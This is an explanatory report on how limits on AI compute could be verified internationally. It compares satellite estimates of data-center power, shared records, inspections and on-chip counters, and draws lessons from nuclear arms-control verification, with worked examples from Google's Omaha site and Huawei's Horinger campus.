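# How well AI compute metrics can be checked by satellites, records, inspectors and on-chip counters

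## Which quantities could be limited, and who could look at them

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic these models require. Companies install them by the thousand in data centers. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, through an enormous amount of arithmetic, and more arithmetic has tended to produce more capable models. The chips are also bulky, use a lot of power and come from very few factories. For these reasons, proposals for an international limit on advanced AI rely largely on limiting compute.

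The proposals differ on what to limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four set numerical thresholds, and the total at which they would ban a training run varies a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two of the four would also cap hardware speed, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations per second. A third, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Total operations, speed and memory have to be checked differently, and a foreign government could observe some of them far more easily than others.

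### From silicon to training FLOP

The quantities that could be limited include a chip's die area, memory and power draw. Die area is the area of silicon in each finished chip. For NVIDIA's H100, it is 814 mm², according to the *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory beside the processor that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA's datasheet.

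Besides memory and power, a chip has a peak speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format that AI models use. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. To add up fleets of different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, does this with 8-bit speeds, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e.

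Real jobs fall well short of the peak, because chips wait for memory and for one another. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. Speed, utilization and time together give training FLOP, the total number of operations that went into training a model:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to companies that must report under the EU's AI Act. For 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilization for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, it gives

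100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A developer can also calculate the total from the size of the model and its training data. For most ordinary language models, training FLOP is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the European Commission calculates 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This method requires the developer's own records, so it is more useful to an inspector than to a satellite analyst.

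The total depends partly on how it is defined. The Commission counts the computing used to produce private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and calculations that a chip repeats to save memory. A data center therefore does more arithmetic than any model's official total includes. When the formula is applied to a whole site, it gives the amount of computing the site could have put into one model if it had done nothing else.

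### What a chip count leaves open

Suppose an observer knows only that a site holds 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30–50%. At that utilization, a run of 30 to 120 days on all the chips would use between 7.7 × 10²⁵ and 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a nearly sevenfold range.

Whether that is a problem depends on the limit. The lowest case is almost eight times a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the highest is only half of a 10²⁷ limit, so the chip count is enough to judge compliance with either. But a limit of 2 × 10²⁶ falls between the lowest and highest cases, so the chip count can't show whether it was exceeded.

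The true range is probably wider, since some developers report utilization far outside 30–50%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18% when restarts are included. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives about 21% for the main phase of training and 8% for a later one, but that run was small (5.7 × 10²² FLOP) and may be a poor guide to the largest runs. The totals in *Thomson* (2026) imply about 65%, based on measurements from training a smaller model. An observer who had to allow for 18% to 65% would face a fourteenfold range. The guess about duration is no more reliable. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and only runs well beyond a year look unlikely.

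Peak speed also needs a definition, because it depends on the type of calculation and the number format. NVIDIA's datasheet lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with an asterisk. That is double the ordinary rate, and the chip reaches it only on calculations with a particular pattern of zeros that it can skip. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers also doubles the speed, without requiring that pattern. The Commission counts operations equally in every format, so changing the format can double a site's training FLOP with no change in the hardware. Under a treaty cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the example cluster would fall just below the limit if measured at 16 bits but reach almost twice the limit at 8 bits.

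### Stocks, flows and uses

| Quantity | Kind | Value for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | stock | 100,000 H100s |
| Die area | stock | 81 m² of silicon |
| High-bandwidth memory | stock | 8 million gigabytes |
| Peak speed, 16-bit | rate the stock allows | 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| IT power | flow | about 128 MW |
| Total site power | flow | about 138 MW |
| Training FLOP, 90 days at 40% | use | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

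Chips, silicon and memory are stocks, which an inspector can check on any day, whether or not the machines are running. Power is a flow, so an observer has to measure it while the machines are on. IT power is the electricity that goes to computing equipment alone, excluding cooling and other overheads. The figure in the table uses Epoch AI's value of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. A site's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of its total power to its IT power, and Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.08 for a modern data center.

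Training FLOP measures how chips were used in the past, and use leaves the fewest outward traces. The same chips in the same building, drawing similar power, could be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The finished model also reveals little about how much training it received. A model with 3.8 billion parameters takes up the same disk space after one trillion tokens of training as after three. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a large leap from locating a data center to determining how its owner uses it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states have no reliable detailed knowledge of one another's computations, so outside observation is of limited use for verifying rules about them. They judge such rules unverifiable today, but verifiable after five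 years of serious work.

A limit on chip stocks can sometimes replace a limit on chip use. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave uncovered, would need about five years at 40% utilization to reach its ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The example cluster would reach it in seven hours. Counting chips is therefore mostly enough if states keep only tiny clusters outside supervision. But states seem more likely to keep large clusters for permitted purposes, given what the chips are worth, and then someone has to check often what those chips are doing.

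### What makes a quantity observable

Observability means how well a verifier can check a quantity, and it has four parts.

Access needed is whatever the host state must permit before the verifier can take a reading. It ranges from nothing for a satellite photograph to a great deal for a look inside a server.

Size of error is how far the reading is likely to be from the true value. The Commission asks developers to estimate their own training FLOP to within 30%. Epoch AI works mostly from public information and labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right to within a factor of three. Some of these estimates rely on an assumed utilization.

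A method can measure large sites accurately but miss small ones entirely. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e.

Resistance to falsification is how hard it would be for the host to fake or hide the evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways a host might try: building the data center underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, buying chips through shell companies, doctoring the activity logs or rewriting the chips' built-in software.

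A precise method is not necessarily hard to falsify. A counter inside a chip might record every operation exactly and still be worthless as evidence if the state under inspection designed the chip and can change the count. A thermal image of a cooling plant is less precise, but the state would have to change the plant's actual heat output to fake it.

### Three questions for a verifier

Under most proposals, each state would declare its large data centers and what they contain. The verifier would then have to determine whether the declared total is correct, whether anything is undeclared, and what the chips are doing.

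Checking a declared total is the easiest of these tasks because the verifier has an address and a number to test, and the main concern is the size of the error. Looking for undeclared facilities means searching a whole country for something that may not exist, and a precise instrument is little help if the hidden site is too small for it to detect. Finding out what the chips are doing depends heavily on logs and data that the host produces, so the main concern is whether the host can falsify them.

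All three need an answer. Baker and colleagues, who use a similar breakdown, point out that a cheating state will choose the route least likely to expose it, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. They add that small violations spread across several parts could add up to a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first if treaty thresholds are lowered, because any building that could hold a small cluster could then be a hidden site. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and a government might well refuse inspectors long before technology became the obstacle.

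### Levels of access

The usual classification comes from Wasil and colleagues, who divided ten methods into three groups by whose cooperation each requires. National technical means, a term from nuclear arms control, are a state's own ways of watching another state without entering it, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Access-dependent methods need the suspected state to admit inspectors to its data centers, chip factories or AI companies. Hardware-dependent methods need chips with agreed features that report the chips' location or activity.

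Records don't fit neatly into this scheme. Wasil and colleagues place energy monitoring and customs data under national technical means. That is right for records a country can get without the host's consent, such as an exporting country's data on its own shipments or data a spy steals from a power grid. But the host must agree to hand over electricity bills or factory logs, and it can edit them first. It therefore makes sense to treat shared records as a separate level between national technical means and on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors examine a facility with the host's consent.

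The deepest level consists of devices on the chip or right next to it. An on-chip counter is a register in the chip or its firmware that records activity such as operations, energy or time in use. Baker and colleagues also propose external devices, including taps on the cables between chips and sensors that measure their power draw, partly because engineers could fit some of these devices to chips already in service. Wasil and colleagues warn that the many chips now in service lack the built-in features that hardware-dependent methods need.

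Deeper access helps most with determining what the chips are doing. It helps much less with finding undeclared sites, because inspectors and on-chip counters can only provide information about sites that have already been found.

### Different hardware on each side

The choice of metric matters more because the two sides own different chips. American developers mostly use chips from Nvidia and Google, while China increasingly relies on its own, especially Huawei's Ascend series, and the number of Chinese chips equivalent to one American chip depends on the metric. If both sides owned the same chips, a limit on any of the stocks would translate directly into a limit on the others.

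A cap on power would allow more compute to owners of more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of Ascend chips on 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. An H100 server needs about 1.3 kilowatts per H100. The same 170 megawatts could therefore power about 133,000 H100s, some 65% more compute, although part of that gap may come from networking equipment that the server figure leaves out.

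Which side a cap favors also depends on whether it limits memory or computing speed. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times Huawei's in 2026 to nine times in 2028. An equal cap on memory would then leave the side with Nvidia chips with nine times the computing speed, while an equal cap on speed would leave the side with Huawei chips with nine times the memory, which is an advantage when running large models. The draft treaty covers a cluster if either its computing capacity or its memory is too large, so it would apply to both sides' clusters, but the two sides would reach different limits.

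Equal peak speed would not guarantee equal results either. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, which would tend to lower utilization. If the software improved, a treaty that had allowed for this handicap would be too generous to China. Negotiators would also have less and less shared evidence for setting these exchange rates, because chips that China makes and installs at home never appear in a foreign supplier's sales records.

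## What arms control learned about limiting things that can be counted

The United States and the Soviet Union had mismatched arsenals when they first limited nuclear weapons, and the Soviet government refused to admit inspectors because it feared spying. The two sides therefore limited missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes), which each could count from orbit. The 1972 agreements did not limit warheads, the bombs that missiles carry, even though the damage an arsenal can do depends more on warheads than on launchers.

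### Launchers and warheads

One of those agreements, known together as SALT I, restricted missile defenses. The other limited the United States to 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It also capped submarine missile tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

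Silos are large and stay in one place, so satellites could count them. Both agreements named national technical means as the way to check compliance. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*). Such promises rule out, for example, jamming a satellite or putting nets over mobile missiles (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

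The negotiators also limited the size of silos to make it harder to replace small missiles with much bigger ones. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10–15%. That still left room for somewhat bigger missiles, since a silo 15% wider has 32% more volume at the same depth.

The larger gap was that counting launchers left out the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was already fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several separate targets. A closed silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or three. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that half of America's land-based missiles would carry three warheads each by 1975. If the other half carried one each, the total in 1,054 silos would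 double to about 2,100 warheads without changing the launcher count.

The Soviet Union then put MIRVs on its own missiles, which could lift heavier loads than American ones. Historians at the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office describe these missiles as a real threat to Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. A missile with several warheads can threaten several silos instead of just one, so MIRVs gave both sides more reason to fear a first strike, and the launcher limit did nothing to prevent this.

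Satellites could easily count launchers, which made it convenient to leave warheads out of the limits, but the two governments still chose to do so. American leaders wanted MIRVs because they were ahead in building them, and *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, calls the decision Nixon and Kissinger's "MIRV mistake". A ban on testing MIRVs might have been checkable from outside, since each side could track the other's missile tests by radar.

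As access improved, later treaties came closer to counting the warheads themselves. START I, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and the two sides exchanged flight-test data. Under New START, signed in 2010, inspectors counted the warheads on missiles directly, while soft covers hid the warheads' design. That treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) says its expiry ended the last binding arrangement for transparency between the two arsenals.

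Counting is also harder when a banned object resembles a permitted one. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, whose first stage was identical, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes. To check for banned missiles leaving assembly plants, the treaty let each side station 30 monitors outside a plant in the other's territory. The monitors never went inside, but they watched the fence and the exits, and measured, weighed or, if necessary, X-rayed anything that came out and was big enough to hold a banned missile.

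### Measuring explosions from a distance

Limits on nuclear tests raised a different problem, because the evidence had a large margin of error. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all tests. Seismometers, which record vibrations in the ground, could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the doubtful sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from seismology, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

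A rough calculation shows why science could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose seismologists could not classify 50 events in a year, and one of them was a secret test. Three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. Whether either chance is enough to deter a cheater depends on how much the cheater fears exposure. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

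The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed underground nuclear tests of up to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Verifiers had to measure an explosion's size, or yield, as well as detect it. Seismologists estimate yield from the magnitude of the seismic waves, using a formula fitted to explosions of known size. Magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so an error of 0.2 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.85.

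In the 1980s the US government put the uncertainty in a nuclear test's measured yield at about a factor of two, with 95% confidence. A reading of 150 kilotons could therefore mean a true yield anywhere from 75 to 300. A state testing exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would have appeared to break it half the time. To falsely accuse such a state in no more than one in forty tests, the verifier would have had to ignore every reading below 300 kilotons, and it would then have missed half of all 300-kiloton tests.

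Measuring at the site reduced the error to about 30%. Engineers lowered a cable into a hole near the explosive and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed it, which depends on the yield. This required each government to let foreign engineers work close to a nuclear device. A reading of 150 kilotons now meant a yield of roughly 115 to 195, so the alarm could be set at 195 instead of 300. The two governments tried the method at each other's test sites in 1988, and the treaty entered into force in 1990, sixteen years after they signed it.

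The yield estimates had a systematic error as well as random error. The American formula relied heavily on tests in Nevada, but the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better, so without a correction the formula overstated Soviet yields. Taking more readings does not remove this kind of error. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but Baker finds no clear case of any state breaking a test-ban treaty. Estimates of AI compute could be biased in the same way if analysts estimated the output of Huawei chips using utilization figures from Nvidia chips.

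### The record of nuclear verification

Baker reviewed how well verification worked for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. In each of these three groups, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. For example, a network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

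This is only limited reassurance, because these systems faced few known attempts at serious cheating. A system that catches only half of all violations still has a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. There may have been few attempts because the systems deterred cheating, or because few states wanted to cheat. Some successful cheating might also still be secret, though Baker thinks this is unlikely to have happened often, since states usually want others to know that they have nuclear weapons.

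The most important failure of the weaker systems concerned undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programs to check that no material is diverted to weapons. Under its original agreements from the early 1970s, each state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while the agreements were in force, and the inspections did not reveal them. Part of Iraq's program was in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Outsiders discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

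The inspectors were doing the job the agreements gave them, which was to check declared sites. According to Baker, the negotiators seem to have assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and report secret sites. They also thought that states would never accept inspectors roaming freely, and that most states could not build all the necessary facilities alone.

After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, the IAEA negotiated Additional Protocols, which let it visit nearly any location in a state, usually with 24 hours' notice. These helped it find unexplained uranium particles at three sites in Iran. But the agency still depends on intelligence agencies to tell it where to look, and its doubts can last for years. In 2021 it had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.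 It has these problems even though it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). Inspectors under an AI agreement would probably also need intelligence agencies to tell them where to look, and could also be left with doubts for years.

### How much doubt to accept

The IAEA uses three numbers to define how much doubt is acceptable. The first is the amount of material that matters, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. The second is the chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, set at 90–95%. The third is how often to inspect, typically every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Critics dispute these numbers, and some say a bomb needs only a half to an eighth as much material, but the standard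 inspectors are trying to meet is clear.

No such standard exists for AI. Daley asks for the same three numbers, which are the size of the undeclared training run the verifier must be able to detect, the probability of detecting it and the time allowed. The time limit could be the hardest to meet, because the cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilization, so monthly checks would barely be in time. Finding a run after training ends "provides information, not a warning", in Daley's words. By then the model can already be copied, whereas uranium enriched in secret must still be made into a weapon.

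Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Even this could start a cycle of suspicion. Monitoring reveals secrets, such as how fast a state can mobilize its chips, so each side restricts what the other may see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden run from power and usage data can also infer a laboratory's schedule from the same data.

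A more hopeful article in Lawfare argues that cryptography could let a state prove that it ran an agreed check on its private data, and prove the result, without revealing the data. Daley accepts that such methods can limit leaks, but doubts that anyone has shown they would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Governments would also still have to decide how much risk to take. The nuclear record gives some support to both views. Under New START, inspectors could count warheads under covers that hid their design, so states can sometimes allow checks without revealing secrets, but it took them decades of negotiation to reach that point.

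Opponents of an agreement can always imagine another way to cheat. In the test-ban debates, they argued that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but digging the cavity and hiding the work would have been difficult, and how much it mattered depended on whose assumptions one used. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn against designing verification around the worst case. They see politics, more than technology, as the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and they expect the same for AI.

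The worst case is easier to set aside when a small violation would change little. A few dozen hidden silos would hardly have altered the nuclear balance in 1972. If a few months' lead in AI gave one side a lasting advantage, a single hidden training run could matter far more, and almost no doubt would be acceptable. Daley concedes that in that case the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring. The case for tolerating some doubt therefore depends on an assumption about AI competition that can't be drawn from nuclear history.

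### How far chips resemble missiles and uranium

Writing on AI governance often compares AI with nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. For verification, the comparison is weakest where it depends on the physical objects being limited. A single large data center can hold about a hundred times as many chips as the United States had silos, and chips fit in a suitcase. Uranium gives off radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but a chip leaves no such trace once it is removed.

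Chips are also easy to replace, so the problem of MIRVs could return with every new generation. If a treaty capped the number of chips, an owner could replace 100,000 H100s with the same number of Google's TPUv7 chips and have 2.3 times the computing speed. Training methods improve too, so the same number of operations produces a better model over time, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb is much more stable. Negotiators can correct for faster chips by limiting total speed, but a limit on hardware can't fully correct for better methods.

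Nuclear technology, like AI, has civilian as well as military uses. Most of what the IAEA inspects is civilian, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Inspectors can look for a physical difference between the two uses, because weapons need much more highly enriched uranium than most reactors do. Chips offer no such difference between permitted and forbidden uses. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that counting and capping suits weapons, and that arms control was never built for a general-purpose technology like AI. This objection is therefore stronger against rules on what chips do than against limits on how many a state has.

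The nuclear comparison works best for manufacturing. The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because making them weapon-usable is the hardest step in building a bomb. Making advanced chips is similarly difficult and takes place in very few factories, so verifiers can start counting there before the chips disperse. But early safeguards negotiators also relied on most states being unable to build a complete nuclear fuel cycle of their own. More states gained that ability over time, and the agreements were slow to change. China's effort to make its own AI chips could weaken a compute agreement in the same way.

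## Estimating a data center's power and chips from satellite images

Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment outside a data center, but not the AI chips under its roof. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so analysts can use the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers inside draw.

Epoch AI built a public database of large AI data centers on this principle, and launched it with 13 American sites in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By late November 2026, the database covered 99 sites with a combined IT power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps in enough detail for outsiders to repeat most of them. Governments have secret sources and probably better images, so their estimates may be more accurate, but they don't publish their errors.

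### Recognizing a site

Analysts usually start with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a permit, and then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings on it from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

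From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, but its combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation sets it apart. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. The generators, usually diesel, are plain boxes in rows beside the building. The substation connects the site to the electricity grid. A warehouse of the same size has only trucks and loading areas around its edges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which tests what images can show at two sites.

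These features vary between countries. An American substation is typically an open gray slab covered with electrical equipment. In China, substations are often inside buildings, so only the cables coming out are visible. A substation next to a data center may also serve other customers.

The detail an analyst can see depends on pixel size. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters wide, small enough to show land clearing and new buildings. The Federation of American Scientists finds that most of the equipment is identifiable at 50 centimeters per pixel, but that the small fans on some cooling units require images sharper than 30 centimeters. A fan 5.5 meters across spans 11 pixels at 50 centimeters and about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image. Analysts can therefore use free images to date a site's construction, but they need commercial or government images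 to estimate its power.

### From fans to megawatts

Large data centers mostly use one of two kinds of outdoor cooling equipment. An evaporative cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water and has a few large fans. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant and has many small fans, with 24 on each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas.

Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas that predict how much heat a unit can remove. The inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. An analyst measures these in an image, counts the units and calculates:

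IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is needed because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so its capacity is larger than the IT power. To get the power of the whole site, the analyst then calculates:

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak PUE compares power capacities, while ordinary PUE is an average over time and is usually a little lower, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for Google, Amazon and other very large cloud companies, and 1.4 for everyone else. The cooling overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE, so a poor choice of overhead can change the estimated IT power by up to 20% at a Google site and up to 40% at most others.

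### A check against a permit in Omaha

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a test of the cooling formula, because a permit document states how much water its cooling towers circulate. In the caption to an image of one building, Epoch AI counts seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and gives a modeled cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environment agency, lists a maximum flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the flow implies

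144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW.

The two results agree to within 1%, but the permit's flow is for 14 towers in two buildings. A building with seven towers would have only about 106 MW of cooling. Either the 210.5 MW also covers both buildings and the caption is misleading, or the formula overestimated the capacity by a factor of two.

The caption is more likely to be wrong. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, lists 79 MW of IT power for each building. If one building had 210.5 MW of cooling, its IT power would be at least 175 MW under the usual assumptions. With half as much cooling, it would be at least 88 MW, which is much closer to 79 MW, though some other adjustment must explain the remaining difference. On this reading, the formula's estimate of 15.0 MW per tower nearly matches the permit's 15.1 MW.

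The permit can still be used to check only the equipment's nominal size. The industry convention assumes the water cools by 10°F as it passes through the tower, but the real drop depends on the weather and how hard the computers are working.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates nearly matched it in both. At other sites, it compared the formula's results with less direct evidence, such as the power implied by a known number of chips. The results were 77% to 118% of these reference values.

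That range probably overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the formula using the same reference data after finding larger errors. For a new site, a better guide is Epoch AI's estimate that the method's figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the method gives 100 MW, the true capacity would then usually be between 71 and 140 MW. Based on manufacturers' specifications, differences in how owners run the equipment could cause errors of up to a factor of two, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large from this cause.

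For a treaty, this raises the same problem as the seismic estimates of nuclear tests. Suppose the treaty limited each site to 100 MW of IT power, and errors were equally likely in both directions. The estimate for a site at the limit would exceed 140 MW about one time in ten. A verifier that accepted this rate of false accusations would have to ignore estimates below 140 MW, and would miss half of all sites with a true capacity of 140 MW.

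Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts noticed the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they could easily have missed one that led to a more plausible number.

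Epoch AI's formula doesn't cover some buildings, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. One of these can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space, but a government that wanted to make its sites harder to assess from satellite images could copy it and accept the extra cost.

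Other evidence can narrow the range. For each building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power from different sources, including cooling equipment, chip numbers and direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Its estimates varied more for Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they ran from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The Federation's study is not a fully independent test, because its author had helped analyze images for Epoch AI's database.

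Errors matter less for a national total than for a single site, as long as they are independent. With 25 sites of equal size, the error would shrink from a factor of 1.4 for each site to about 7% for the total, at the same 80% confidence. But the formula could be biased for a whole country. If Chinese cooling units removed more heat than products of the same size in Epoch AI's sample, every estimate for China would be too low, and adding more sites would not reduce the bias. American seismologists had a similar problem when they applied a formula based on nuclear tests in Nevada to explosions in Kazakhstan.

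### From megawatts to chips

To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI divides the IT power by the power that each chip accounts for:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers everything in the server besides the AI chips, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead covers equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumes the product of the two overheads is 1.74.

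An H100 server draws 1.82 times as much power as its chips alone, and IT equipment outside the servers adds another 14%. Each 700 W chip therefore accounts for about 1.45 kW of IT power (700 W × 1.82 × 1.14). By this formula, the earlier example of 100,000 H100s would need about 145 MW. The 128 MW given earlier counted only the servers.

The last step converts the chips to computing speed, and the speed to H100-equivalents:

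speed = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP/s per chip

H100e = speed ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s)

These calculations require knowing the type of chip, which an image almost never shows. In Epoch AI's database, the chip type comes from either a company's disclosure or an estimate that is usually based on who owns the chips and which chips were selling in the previous quarter. If Google owns the site, for example, the chips are probably TPUs, the AI processors Google designs for itself.

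Analysts can occasionally infer which chips a building uses from its cooling equipment. One building at Abilene had the same design as its neighbors but slightly larger chillers, which suggested that it held the same number of servers, each using more power. This was consistent with Nvidia's newer B300 chip, whose sales were growing at the time. The analysts could make this inference only because they already knew which chips were on the market.

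Google's Omaha data center shows how much the chip type matters. Epoch AI estimates that each of the three finished buildings has 79 MW of IT power. It also estimates that the first building, which opened in April 2024, provides 40,000 H100e, the second, which opened about seven months later, provides 48,000, and the third, which opened around June 2026, provides 111,000. If Google refitted the oldest building with the chips assumed for the newest, its computing speed would nearly triple, but the cooling equipment outside might not change.

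### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Foreign analysts know less about the chips in Chinese data centers, so the method requires more assumptions there. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies it to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. According to Huawei's documents, the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large AI models. It has three zones, West, South and North, each with nearly identical three-story buildings.

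The two zones differed in their cooling equipment. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. The buildings in the South zone had many more cooling units. The equipment in both zones had not changed for at least six months, so the North zone's cooling was probably not just unfinished. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power per unit of space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, and excluded it.

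That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South. The cooling formula gave them a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW.

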